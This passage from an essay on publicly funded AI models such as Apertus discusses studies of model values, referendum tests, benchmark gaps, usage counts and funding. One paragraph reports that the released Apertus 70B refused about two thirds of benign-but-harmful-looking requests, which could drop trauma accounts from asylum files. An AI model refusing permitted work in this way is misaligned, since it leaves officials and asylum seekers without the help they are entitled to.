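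The two studies' findings on DeepSeek are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Negru and colleagues also found that DeepSeek departed from the Chinese profile on several dimensions, including power and indulgence. Qwen was the model that fitted the profile, and Luther and Brown didn't test it.

Their survey also produced some odd results. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4, both American, came out closest to Iran, and France's Mistral Large was not close to any of the six countries, including France. The questions cover things like job security and free time, and a model's answers to them probably don't mean what a person's would. A general American tilt is still plausible, but the distances are too unreliable to show which country a particular model most resembles.

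Luther and Brown also used the system prompt to specify a culture, and seven of the eight models moved closer to the chosen countries overall. For France the instruction backfired, and every model ended up closer to the United States than to France. A ministry could therefore change a commercial model's apparent culture with a short instruction, though not always in the direction it wanted.

Negru and colleagues suspect that developers introduce national values in post-training, while Luther and Brown attribute them to the training data. Neither team tested its explanation. Even if a model clearly showed national values, that would be poor evidence that citizens had influenced it. If Qwen does reflect Chinese values, that may be because of Chinese text, Alibaba's staff or the government's content rules, none of which Chinese citizens vote on.

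Yao and colleagues compared the values of regional and general models with those of people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Instructing the models to answer as a member of the culture brought both kinds closer to the participants' values, but a substantial gap remained. A random group of people from a country was still a better guide to the values of others there than a model was, so building a model for a region evidently doesn't remove the need to ask the people who live there.

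The same data give reason to doubt the idea of a single national target, because values differed almost as much between demographic groups within a country (0.306 on average) as between countries (0.354). A model that matched the Korean average exactly could still be almost as far from older Koreans, for example, as from another country's average.

### Whether survey answers predict decisions

These studies assume that a model's answers to general statements predict how it will respond to real political questions. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested this assumption on Swiss politics. He gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a website that matches Swiss voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. He also asked nine leading models how they would vote in 48 real referendums, including the 2021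 vote on face coverings, based on summaries from the government's official booklets.

On Smartvote, the models formed a tight cluster to the left of the average member of parliament. Models from different developers agreed with one another more than politicians from the same party did (92.3% against 88.6%). Neither the developer's country nor whether the weights were open predicted a model's position. This counts against the idea that models reflect the politics of their home countries, at least when the questions are asked in German.

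On the referendums, most models instead agreed more with the centre and centre-right parties than with any others. Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points, compared with 6 for the liberal FDP, though part of the fall came from replacing a four-point scale with yes-or-no answers.

Barmettler then checked whether the models furthest to the left on Smartvote also voted furthest to the left. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, was −0.25 (p = 0.55). This is weak evidence that there is no link, because one of the nine models, Gemini, refused to answer almost every question, and with only eight models a correlation must reach about ±0.74 to be statistically significant. The shift towards the centre is better established, because it was consistent enough across the eight models to give the lowest p-value possible for a sample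 of that size (0.008).

One likely reason is that left-wing parties recommend more changes to the law, so a model that tends to reject specific changes will look more centrist in a referendum. Grok and Mistral were extreme cases, voting no in 94% and 83% of the referendums, largely regardless of whether a proposal was progressive or conservative. Testing a public model only on its principles could miss this tendency.

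Answers also varied by language. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages in 98% of the referendums, but Mistral did so in only half. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% of the time in Romansh, where it also refused to answer 42% of the questions. A Swiss public model that answered consistently in Romansh would be valuable to Romansh speakers, even if its politics were the same as a commercial model's.

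GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 47 of the 48 referendums. Swiss voters had no say over OpenAI's training, so any agreement is luck in Barry's sense. The model may also have remembered the results. Barmettler checked for this using votes held after a model's release. Two older models did only slightly worse on these, but there were just eight such votes for each, and the check provides little evidence about GPT-5.4.

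### Whether rankings are stable

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) examined how much a model's measured values depend on the circumstances of the test. It tested 20 models, including several from Russian developers, on 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options. The scenarios measured whether a model leaned towards secular or religious values, and towards personal freedom or obedience. Depending on the scenario, the model gave advice, acted for a user, chose on someone's behalf or judged what another person had done.

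To find out whether the models kept their order across these four roles, the researchers used Kendall's coefficient of concordance, *W*. If *m* conditions each rank *n* models without ties, then

*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

Here *S* measures how much the models' rank totals vary, by summing the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. If every condition gives the same order, *W* is 1. Random orders give about 1/*m*, or 0.25 for four roles. The actual *W* was 0.74 for freedom and 0.51 for secular values.

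The order was therefore much more stable than chance would produce, but mainly at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second for both kinds of value in every role, while GPT-5 always ranked in the bottom quarter for personal freedom. Both models are American, which is another reason to doubt that a developer's country determines a model's values. In the middle of the ranking, one model moved from 19th place to 4th when its role changed.

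Scores were less stable than rankings. On average, the models chose the secular or freedom-favouring option 57% of the time when acting for a user and 80% of the time when judging someone else. A tester could therefore make a public model look more liberal than a commercial one by asking the public model to judge and the commercial model to act. Switching from English to Russian had smaller effects, and models from Russian developers didn't react to the switch differently from other models.

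Didenko and colleagues used only one prompt template, so they didn't test whether rewording the instructions would change the models' ranking. They also kept the two options in a fixed order, usually with the secular or freedom-favouring option second. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore have scored too high. The study had no human participants, so the test can rank models but can't show which is closest to any country's people.

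### What is known about Apertus

Neither Barmettler nor Didenko and colleagues tested Apertus. The most direct evidence about its values is Swissinfo's 2025 report that it shares biases with commercial systems. This similarity probably doesn't reflect what citizens wanted, since the charter that survey respondents approved opposes discrimination. The biases more likely came from text or training answers that Apertus shares with other models.

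Apertus's political leanings would be easy to test, because Barmettler has published his code and data. A researcher could give Apertus the Smartvote questions and the referendum booklets in all four languages, and add referendums held after its training so that it could not answer from memory. If its answers fell in the same cluster as those of the other 66 models, the claim that home-grown models automatically have different politics would look even weaker. If they fell outside it, the test would not show whether the charter, the filters or chance explained the difference.

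### An experiment that could identify influence

To identify the cause, researchers would have to train Apertus with and without citizens' principles. A citizens' assembly could first choose some questions on which its members disagree, such as veils, neutrality and assisted dying, and write down both what the majority wants and what the minority wants. The researchers would then compare four versions of the smaller Apertus model:

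| Version | Text used in the charter training | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | Shows how the model answers without this stage |
| Developers' | The current charter | Shows the effect of training on a sensible charter that the assembly didn't write |
| Majority | The charter with the majority's clauses | Shows what the assembly's decision changes |
| Minority | The charter with the minority's clauses | Shows whether the opposite decision would have produced a different model |

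The minority version is the most important addition. If a model already did what the majority wanted, it would not change, and without the minority version the researchers couldn't tell whether the citizens lacked influence or had no need to use it.

Everything else about the training should stay the same, including the AI judge. The training questions would have to cover the disputed subjects, unlike the safety questions used for Apertus 1.5. The researchers should train each version several times, because two runs on the same text can produce slightly different models. Four runs for each of the three charters would take about 3,000 processor-hours at the rate reported for Apertus 1.5.

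People who had no part in the training would write the test questions. The questions should include general statements and concrete decisions, in all the national languages and several wordings, since the studies by Barmettler and by Didenko and colleagues suggest that a single format can mislead. The models should answer in their own words. The researchers would run the test without a system prompt, then repeat it with the recommended one to see whether any difference remains in ordinary use.

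Randomly chosen residents would then judge the answers blind. For each question, they would read one answer from the majority version and one from the minority version, in random order, and decide which better fits the majority's clause. A separate group would choose the answer they would rather get from a public chatbot. The groups need to be separate because Yao and colleagues found that people often prefer an answer for its helpfulness or accuracy.

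If the clauses had no effect, the judges would pick the majority version's answer about half the time. With *n* questions, the standard error of that share is √(0.25/*n*). For 100 questions this is 5 percentage points, so a share between about 40% and 60% could be chance. With 400 questions the range narrows to about 45% to 55%. Judging 400 pairs would take 100 residents if five people judged each pair and everyone read 20 pairs.

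Repeating the same questions gives less information than asking new ones. Didenko and colleagues collected at least 6,300 usable answers from each model, but answers to the same scenario were so alike that each model's full set typically carried only as much information as about 227 independent answers.

The researchers should report results for each subject separately, since an average could hide a strong effect on one of them. They could also compare both versions with a commercial chatbot. If the chatbot answered like the majority version while the minority version answered differently, Swiss citizens would have real influence over their own model, even though that influence made no difference for now to the answers they got.

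## Capability gaps and how many people public models reach

The fourth condition, how many people a public model reaches, depends partly on the model's quality, because people and organisations with a choice tend to pick the model that works best.

### The gap in 2025 and 2026

When Apertus came out in September 2025, its 70B version scored well below Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model less than half its size. Hernández-Cano and colleagues reported 69.6% for Apertus and 83.7% for Qwen on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and 30.8% and 69.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Winkler, in *Apertus tested* (2025), found that Apertus wrote excellent French and translated well into Romansh, but when asked its name in Romansh, it replied that there might be a typing error.

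Apertus 1.5 improved on nearly every test, but so did its competitors. Xu and colleagues compared it with other open models of similar size, including EuroLLM, the other European public model with published results. The percentages below come from tests run without the optional "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | EuroLLM 22B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B |
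|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 69.0 | 80.1 | 87.6 | 90.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 58.5 | 72.1 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 27.8 | 52.9 | 38.0 | 65.3 | 59.9 | 78.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 51.6 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 92.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 71.2 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 90.9 |
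| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 66.3 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 77.8 |

Google's Gemma outscores Apertus even on questions about Switzerland. On GPQA, neither public model scores much above the 25% expected from guessing.

Apertus now trails the best open-weight model in each comparison by 26 points in mathematics, down from 38, but the gap on MMLU is still 14 points. The same gap means a higher ratio of errors when scores are closer to 100%, so Apertus now makes about two and a half times as many errors on MMLU as the leader, up from nearly twice as many in 2025. These comparisons are rough because the two reports may have used different test settings.

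The 70B version of Apertus, the Swiss AI Initiative's model, scores lower than Meta's Llama 3.3 on 17 of the 19 general tests that Xu and colleagues list. Llama 3.3 has the same number of parameters and dates from December 2024. The Apertus website's description of the model as "competitive with top open models at an equivalent scale" is therefore generous for the 70B version.

The best closed models are much further ahead. *Model Comparison*, a page on LLMBase, lists GPQA scores of 27.2% for Apertus 1.0 and 93.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. On a difficult test of command-line work, the scores are 0% and 60.6%. Apertus 1.5 scores only about four points higher than Apertus 1.0 on GPQA, and OpenAI has already replaced GPT-5.5.

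### Why the gap exists

Limited computing power is the most obvious cause of the capability gap. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a company in Ticino that builds AI systems, told Swissinfo that Apertus 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models at its launch. He said that closing the gap would take new training runs, computing capacity and investment. The Apertus team also has to share its supercomputer. For about two weeks during the development of version 1.5, another project needed the whole machine, so the team could train only at night and at weekends.

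But computing power doesn't explain everything. Ai2 used about 1.4 million processor-hours to train Olmo 3 32B, less than a quarter of what the first Apertus 70B took, and the updated Olmo 3.1 beats Apertus 1.5 70B on 12 of the 19 tests. Apertus scores lower in English partly because its team devoted about 40% of the pretraining text to other languages, a choice that many Swiss people would probably support. Olmo does worse than Apertus on questions about Switzerland and on most multilingual tests.

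The team also left out some data for legal reasons, including text with restrictive licences and pages from sites that had opted out. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that being truly open-source rules out some data, which affects performance. Damiano Binaghi, Artificialy's head of deep learning, expects only a slight loss of quality. Apertus's unusually strict filters may account for some of the difference, but openness alone can't be the cause, since Olmo's developers also publish their training data.

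Apertus has also had less of the reinforcement learning that improves reasoning, in which a program checks the model's solutions. Apertus 1.0 had none. When the team added a stage of it for version 1.5, the 70B model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 44% to 56%. More of this training would probably improve the model much further. With thinking switched on, it solved 22% of the problems in AIME 2025, an American school competition, while the thinking version of Olmo 3.1 solved 79%. Olmo's example answers may also explain some of that difference.

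### What the usage figures count

By September 2026, people and machines had downloaded Apertus from Hugging Face more than four million times, and its community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments. Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants* (2026) reported over six million downloads by late October, ahead of France's Mistral.

A download may not represent a new user. A researcher can download a model, test it for an afternoon and delete it, and a server that restarts may download the same files again. The September and October figures therefore don't show that Apertus gained two million users in about two months.

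Download counts can also understate how many people use a model. The canton of Ticino needs only one copy to serve its whole administration. People don't download anything when they use Apertus in Proton's Lumo assistant or on Public AI's website, where the smaller model is available without a login. According to Netzwoche, encryption keeps Lumo conversations private, so the developers see only the feedback that users volunteer. As a result, nobody can find out how many Lumo users ask about politics.

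OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, which, compared with Apertus's downloads, leaves little doubt that Apertus has a tiny share of the consumer market. A ratio of the two figures would be meaningless, however, because one counts people in a week and the other counts file transfers over a year. OpenAI's figure is also worldwide, whereas Swiss citizens' influence over what their compatriots read depends on which models are used in Switzerland. It probably omits many people who use OpenAI's models through other companies' services, just as the download count omits most people who use Apertus indirectly. Neither figure measures how often people ask questions on which a model's values matter.

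ZüriCityGPT is a chatbot that the agency Liip built to answer questions using the City of Zurich's official web pages. Its main site used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and a separate site used Apertus. Over eight months, Liip recorded more than 39,000 conversations on the main site and 3,400 on the Apertus site, or about 8% of the total. Most users probably never compared the two models, because they went to the main site, where Liip had already chosen the model.

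### The objection that few people use a weaker model

A critic of public models can argue that all the work on charters and assemblies is wasted if the resulting model is worse than free alternatives, because people will use ChatGPT and be affected by its values whatever the citizens' assembly decided. On this view, a government that wants to give citizens influence should concentrate on the models they already use. Three replies to this objection are each partly right.

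#### Public services can supply the users

A public body can give a model users by providing it to its own employees, without having to win over consumers. Ticino's employees use Apertus to translate between languages such as Italian, German, Romanian and Ukrainian. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* (2026) explains that the canton wanted to keep sensitive documents and the technology under its own control. Employees use whatever system the canton provides, and the migration office doesn't need the stronger mathematics that a leading closed model might offer.

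This works only if the model is good enough for the service, which is less clear for answering residents' questions. Liip upgraded both versions of ZüriCityGPT in July 2026 and scored the answers automatically:

| Measure | Apertus 1.5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers to real users | 59% | 87% |
| Average score on 20 identical questions (out of 6) | 4.70 | 5.15 |
| Better answer to those 20 questions | 2 | 6 |
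| Answers supported by the sources, from 0 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.84 |

The two systems tied on the other 12 questions. Luna is only the smallest and cheapest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, but some of Apertus's disadvantage came from the software around it. Liip used a weaker search model to find source text for Apertus and, because Apertus cost about four times as much per token, gave it only half as much text per question. On a question about Zurich's age, Apertus got full marks in German but 2 out of 6 in English, probably because the search model was poor at matching an English question with German pages.

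A city council would have to weigh these results against the benefits of a model whose values its residents can inspect. Liip had not used Apertus in any client project by September because it felt the model wasn't ready. If councils adopted it anyway, residents would gain influence over the model's values but get worse answers about services such as rubbish collection.

Public services also reach people without giving them influence. Many people whose papers are handled by Ticino's migration office are foreigners, who cannot vote for the parliament that funds Apertus. They also can't choose a different office, and Pettit's standard for control is most demanding when people have no such choice.

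#### Other developers can carry the model further

Apertus has more than a hundred known derivatives, so its developers don't have to find every user themselves. Besides the version from AI Singapore, EPFL's announcement of Apertus 1.5 mentions MeditronFO, a framework for building medical models, which uses Apertus as one of its foundations. The Apertus team has also released 16 compact versions that could run on machines not powerful enough for the large model.

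However, a derivative may not keep the original model's values. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on example answers can shift a model's positions by accident, so a developer who adds thousands of medical or Indonesian examples may overwrite much of what the Swiss team taught the model about contested questions. If the developer starts from the base model, the derivative inherits only the influence of the pretraining text, because the Swiss team's example answers and charter training came later.

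If a derivative keeps Apertus's values, it extends Swiss choices to people who had no part in them. The number of derivatives is good evidence that other developers find Apertus useful, but counting their users as part of its reach would wrongly suggest that those users have influence over the model.

#### Many tasks do not need the strongest model

The third reply has the best evidence. Xu and colleagues compared translations of Swiss government texts between German, French, Italian and English, using an automatic quality score from 0 to 100. The 8B version of Apertus 1.5 came within 0.6 points of Gemma 4 31B in all twelve directions, although Gemma is almost four times its size. Apertus was clearly ahead in Romansh. Human raters gave its translations from German into Sursilvan, a regional variety, 77%, compared with 3.5% for EuroLLM and 0% for a small Mistral model. The raters came from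 the developers and their professional contacts, but they didn't know which model produced each translation, and the difference is too large for favouritism to explain.

Artificialy often prefers Apertus for clients' translations, particularly for sensitive documents or text in the four national languages. Binaghi says Apertus is weaker at agentic work, in which a model carries out several steps by itself, such as comparing and booking flights.

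This reply answers the objection about quality but creates a problem for the argument about values. Apertus is most competitive at rewriting or looking up existing text and least competitive at complex reasoning and independent action, where a model has to weigh competing aims and its values are more likely to affect the result. If people use the public model to translate letters but ask a commercial chatbot whether to support a veil ban, citizens will mostly influence how AI handles less contentious tasks.

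### Whether translation and document search involve values

Most of this work involves no contested values. Liip's test had 20 questions, including when the city collects paper and how to dispose of a Teflon pan. Only the one about Zurich's efforts on climate protection invites much political disagreement. The chatbot could draw only on the city's own website, so its answer to that question will tend to present the administration's view, whichever model writes it. Residents who want a more critical answer should ask the city to add other sources.

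A model's values can affect translation more than they seem to. A model could translate the German word *Verhüllungsverbot* as "ban on face coverings" or "burqa ban", and the second makes the measure sound directed at Muslims. It also has to choose a gender for a doctor or a cleaner when the original doesn't specify one. The biases that Ibrahim reported in Apertus can appear in a routine letter as well as in a political argument. Each choice is small, but an office that translates thousands of documents will repeat it many times, and recipients usually can't tell that the model made a choice.

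Romansh has five regional varieties and a standard written form, and its speakers have long argued about which to use. The Apertus team trained its model to translate into all six. On an automatic scale from 0 to 100, the 8B version scored 66 for the standard form but only 54 for Sutsilvan, one of the smallest varieties. *Apertus übersetzt jetzt besser ins Romanische* (2026) reports that Lia Rumantscha, the umbrella organisation for Romansh speakers, credits its own translation system with contributing to the improvement. A small language community thus helped change what a public model can do, though not how it discusses contested subjects.

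Refusals may matter most in practice. Xu and colleagues tested Apertus on requests that look harmful but mostly aren't. The 70B model refused 2.9% of them after learning from example answers, and 67.6% by the end of its training. Some refusals were reasonable, and the test didn't involve translation. But a migration office handles accounts of torture, trafficking and sexual violence, and a model that avoided these subjects could leave an important passage out of someone's asylum file. Most of the increase came from general preference training, and the released 70B model had no charter training, so this caution is a significant value that citizens apparently never discussed.

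Document search involves more political judgment when the documents are political. The Basel news outlet Bajour uses Apertus to prepare local political news for its daily newsletter. Its journalists have also built a tool that searches years of cantonal parliament transcripts for inconsistencies between what politicians said and what they later did. Suppose a politician opposed a veil ban on religious freedom grounds and later supported a ban on masks at demonstrations. One model might report this as a contradiction, while another might treat the two as separate issues or not mention them. Only a few journalists see the model's answer, but if they publish a story based on it, thousands of voters may read about the supposed contradiction before an election.

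## Public money and public computing power

Bajour's journalists can keep running their version of Apertus for as long as they like, because its weights are public. If Swiss residents later want the model to judge politicians' inconsistencies differently, somebody has to pay for more training. The fifth condition, continuity, depends on that money and on access to computing power.

### What the projects have had to spend

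Published figures for public models are hard to compare because some cover only computing time and others mostly salaries. BigScience estimated the value of its computing grant when it released BLOOM (SiliconANGLE, 2022). Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* has the most useful figure for Apertus, given in processor-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). heise online's *OpenEuroLLM aims to make AI in EU more independent and diverse* gives the European budget, and Marca Chile's *Latin America now has its first artificial intelligence model* (2026) gives the Latin American one. TNO publishes the size of the Dutch grant, and Singapore's government announced its programme in December 2023.

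| Effort | Resources | Date | What they cover | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | About €3 million | 2021–22 | Computing time on Jean Zay | SiliconANGLE |
| Apertus | 10 million processor-hours a year | By 2025 | Computing time on Alps for the whole Swiss AI Initiative | Schneier on Security |
| OpenEuroLLM | €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million comes from an EU programme | From February 2025 | The partners' work; time on European supercomputers appears to be extra | heise online |
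| GPT-NL | €13.5 million | From late 2023 | Development of the first version | TNO |
| SEA-LION | S$70 million (about US$52 million) | December 2023 | A national research programme that includes SEA-LION | Singapore's government |
| Latam-GPT | About US$550,000 | By February 2026 | Development of the first version | Marca Chile |

Sources disagree about who provided most of even the smallest of these budgets. Marca Chile says most of the money came from CAF, the region's development bank, while Tech Policy Press reports that CAF contributed $250,000 and CENIA, the Chilean centre leading the project, about $300,000.

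### The price of training Apertus

Training a model like Apertus on 4,096 processors for 90 days would take about 8.8 million processor-hours. In 2025, cloud companies commonly charged $2 to $3 an hour for Nvidia's H100, a comparable processor, so the run would cost roughly $18 million to $27 million, or about $22 million at $2.50 an hour. These figures are a ceiling, because the team didn't always use all 4,096 processors. Pretraining the 70B version took 6 million processor-hours, which would cost $15 million at $2.50 an hour.

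Switzerland never paid such a rental bill, because its national supercomputing centre already had the machine, Alps. It mainly gave up the other research that Alps could have done in that time. The rental price includes electricity, which cost more than a million francs for the training phase, according to *Compliant by design*, an article from SATW, the Swiss academy of engineering sciences.

The estimate excludes the salaries of the more than 100 scientists who worked on the model, data preparation, and running the finished model for users. It also excludes experiments and failed runs, which can cost more than the final run. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, and that a minority of its research computing went into the final training of released models. If the Apertus team worked similarly, its total computing bill would be more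 than twice the estimate.

Leading companies spend far more. In February 2026 Alphabet, which owns Google, said it planned capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, mainly on servers and data centres. That is about $20 million an hour, roughly the estimated price of training Apertus. Much of this money pays for search, serving cloud customers and running existing models, rather than for training Gemini. But a public institute would still need a budget hundreds of times larger than any in the table to match a frontier developer.

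### Whether citizens need a model trained from scratch

Citizens who want to change a model's values may not need much computing power, because most deliberate choices about values are made in post-training, which uses very little. Slides from GPT-NL (2026) list 88 processors for about four and a half months of pretraining, and 32 processors for about 12 hours of fine-tuning on example answers. A table in the slides uses the same price of $2.50 an hour for these and other training stages.

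| Training stage | Processor-hours | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 70B, pretraining | 6 million | $15 million |
| GPT-NL, pretraining | 285,000 | $710,000 |
| Latam-GPT, further pretraining of Meta's model | 119,000 (estimate) | $300,000 |
| GPT-NL, fine-tuning on example answers | 384 | $960 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, charter training | 256 | $640 |

The Latam-GPT estimate assumes that computing needs grow in proportion to the amount of training text. Latam-GPT's base model has as many parameters as the larger Apertus model, and CENIA trained it on about 2% as many tokens as the Swiss team used, so it should have needed about 2% of the computing. This estimate is consistent with the project's small budget.

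Pretraining GPT-NL, the Dutch model, used over 700 times as much computing as fine-tuning it. The gap between pretraining and all of post-training would be a little smaller, because GPT-NL had not yet gone through preference training or reinforcement learning. The main expense in post-training is people. Five engineers at an assumed $200,000 a year each would cost a million dollars a year, enough to pay for more than 1,500 runs of the Apertus charter training. Writing 15,000 Dutch example answers and holding a citizens' assembly would also cost money, but a city could afford them.

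There are still good reasons to train from scratch. TNO does so to avoid inheriting personal data, copyright problems or text of unknown origin from an existing model. A builder that starts with its own corpus can give small languages more weight and trace a political leaning to the texts it came from. It also doesn't depend on foreign companies continuing to publish strong open-weight models. Those companies can't recall weights already downloaded, but these would gradually become outdated.

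Not every country needs to pretrain its own model. One public institution could train a fully open base model, and others could add their own languages, example answers and charters, as AI Singapore did when it adapted Apertus. Citizens in each country would control this adaptation, which is cheaper than pretraining and probably has the most effect on how the model answers a question about veils. They would have no say in pretraining unless the institutions shared control of it, but they could at least inspect the data.

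Under this division of labour, a government that adapts an existing model could also afford to train it again after every election. If it spent its whole budget on one large pretraining run instead, it might have nothing left when citizens saw the model's answers and asked for changes.

### Who receives public computing time

Some governments pay for computing power and let others decide what to train. Three programmes illustrate how this works:

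| Programme | Who may apply | Who allots the time | Public say over the resulting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (United States) | Mainly researchers and teachers based in the country | The National Science Foundation and its partners, after reviewing proposals | None apparent |
| AI factories (European Union) | Start-ups, other companies, researchers and public bodies | EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, and the host countries | None apparent |
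| CalCompute (California) | Still to be decided | Still to be decided | Seats for unions and public-interest groups on the planning body |

The American programme began as a pilot in January 2024, partly using computing power donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. In 2025 the National Science Foundation invited bids to run a permanent operations centre. Applicants for computing time propose a project, and reviewers judge whether it is worthwhile and feasible. Reviewers may reject a proposal that seems irresponsible, but they don't ask the public how a resulting chatbot should discuss subjects such as abortion.

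Europe's AI factories combine supercomputers with technical help, and one of their main aims is to support companies. The Netherlands plans to add one in Groningen for businesses, researchers and public authorities. According to IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026), the government will present its plan for the factory in early 2027. In 2027 and 2028, it will also let the public comment online on the opportunities and limits of AI, but most of these comments will probably come too late to affect the plan.

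California gives outsiders a more formal role. A state law of September 2025 provides for a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, with three seats for labour organisations and three for groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The consortium must propose how to choose which projects receive computing time, in a report due by January 2027. The provision takes effect only once the legislature funds it. Because the consortium only advises the legislature, which makes the decisions, these six members' role counts as placation on Arnstein's ladder. They could still recommend rules that give the public more power over the models.

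The French system that supported BLOOM shows how few people such programmes serve directly. In 2024, GENCI, the French supercomputing agency, handled 2,117 requests through 11 thematic committees and had 5,156 users from academic and industrial research. Even if all these users lived in France, they would make up only about one in 13,000 residents. Other residents help pay for the machines but have no say in what the users train.

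Defenders of these programmes can rightly say that access gives researchers some of the power that a few companies would otherwise hold. Citizens benefit indirectly when independent researchers test models or reveal their biases. But a professor who receives a million processor-hours and trains a chatbot has as much freedom over its values as a company would. Having more such professors gives citizens more models to choose from, but still no way to make any professor change a model's answers.

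Small rule changes could help. A programme could attach the same conditions to computing time that a ministry could attach to a grant, such as requiring developers to explain publicly any refusal to follow citizens' advice. It could also reserve some time for civic groups. EuroHPC's quicker procedure for companies offers up to 50,000 processor-hours, enough for about 195 runs of the Apertus charter training. With that much time and some technical help, an association of Romansh speakers or Muslim women could train its own version of Apertus and show the public how its answers differ.

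### Current AI and its chatbot

Current AI, a non-profit that France helped launch at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, wants to provide the missing money and a product for ordinary users. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* describes the non-profit as mobilising $2.5 billion over five years to build a public alternative to proprietary AI.

Most of that sum is still a target. Current AI announced $400 million at its launch (*Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership*, Current AI, 2025). Seventeen months later, *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that commitments had passed $400 million, about 16% of the target. The total therefore seems to have grown little since the launch. The French government gave €100 million, and other funders include the Ford and MacArthur foundations,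 Salesforce and Google. Current AI wants to offer an alternative to one of Google's products, among others.

Current AI's first product is Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot that runs on Apertus. Current AI chose the model after an evaluation of open-weight models' data origins, openness, governance and multilingual ability. It built the chatbot in seven weeks with help from open-source developers. This is good evidence that a public model can save others years of work.

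Alpha Chat doesn't present itself as a person or encourage people to keep chatting. It tells users how much time and energy they have spent, lets them delete their data with one click, and can display the tools it is using. Many people would welcome the values these features reflect, but Current AI and its partners chose them. EPFL emphasises that it does not run Alpha Chat, so Swiss voters have no say, even indirectly, over the instructions Current AI gives the chatbot.

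Current AI's project site uses the slogan "AI built and owned by the public". Open licences let anyone use and change the components, which is a kind of common ownership, but the public has no apparent right to elect Current AI's directors or vote on the chatbot's behaviour. Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, says the backers are funders, not investors, so they don't expect a financial return. This removes one commercial pressure, but the organisation still depends on whoever decides whether to renew its funding.

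### Foreign chips, short grants and corporate partners

Public builders rely on American hardware, and the terms of access can change quickly. Alps has about 11,000 Nvidia processors, the Dutch team trained GPT-NL on Nvidia's H100s, and CENIA built the first version of Latam-GPT on Amazon's cloud. SATW says Switzerland was fortunate to buy its chips before the American government restricted exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that left Switzerland off the list of close allies that could import advanced chips freely. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

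Citizens could decide to change their model and find that the builder can't get the chips to do so. A chip manufacturer has no direct influence over how a model discusses religion, and an export ban would not alter an existing model. Large pretraining runs would stop under a ban, but post-training needs so few processors that a country could probably continue it for years on old machines, which is another advantage of separating the two stages.

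Complete independence is unrealistic for most countries. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) recommends that they choose which parts to build at home and rely on trusted partners for the rest. *Kabinet trekt 185 miljoen euro uit voor nieuwe nationale supercomputer* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the Dutch cabinet has set aside €185 million to replace Snellius, the supercomputer used for GPT-NL, and would prefer to order the new one in Europe. A European manufacturer would probably still install American processors. The new machine will serve Dutch science generally, so its funding doesn't depend on the success of one language model.

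Short grants are a more immediate problem. BigScience called itself a one-year workshop, and its members moved on when it ended. GPT-NL has trained its first model, but Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) concludes that €13.5 million is too little for the project to complement or compete with the leading models. Lokke Moerel, a law professor who has advised the project, says that the Netherlands is good at experiments but reluctant to keep funding them. Saskia Lensink, the product manager, says in an interview published by TNO (2026) that many people realised only later that the work doesn't end with a first version.

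GPT-NL's grant also requires it to recover its running costs, so organisations have to pay to use the weights. This could keep the project going after the grant ends, but it gives the developers a reason to listen to paying customers before ordinary citizens who want the model to discuss politics differently, since those citizens bring in no revenue. Three of the first five trials had money from the interior ministry, and the other two involved TNO and the forensic institute, both of which helped build the model. These customers want help with official letters, residents' questions and criminal evidence.

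The Swiss project has steadier access to computing. The Swiss AI Initiative allots its time through repeated calls for projects, and the third call distributed 8.5 million processor-hours. The project may outgrow this supply, because Schlag's slides describe an Apertus 2.0 up to ten times as large as the first version. If the computing needed for training rose in proportion, pretraining would take 60 million processor-hours, or six years of the initiative's annual allowance. The actual figure will probably be much lower, because Schlag expects the larger model to need no more computing to run, which suggests that it will use only some of its parameters for each token.

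Companies can fill such gaps. Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecoms company, is a strategic partner of the initiative. In a slide presentation, Schlag invites other firms to take up multi-year partnerships with their own research budgets or donation plans. Intel and Amazon are among the partners of Public AI, the non-profit that hosts Apertus. In October 2026, Microsoft promised CENIA computing credits worth $250,000, equal to nearly half of Latam-GPT's original budget.

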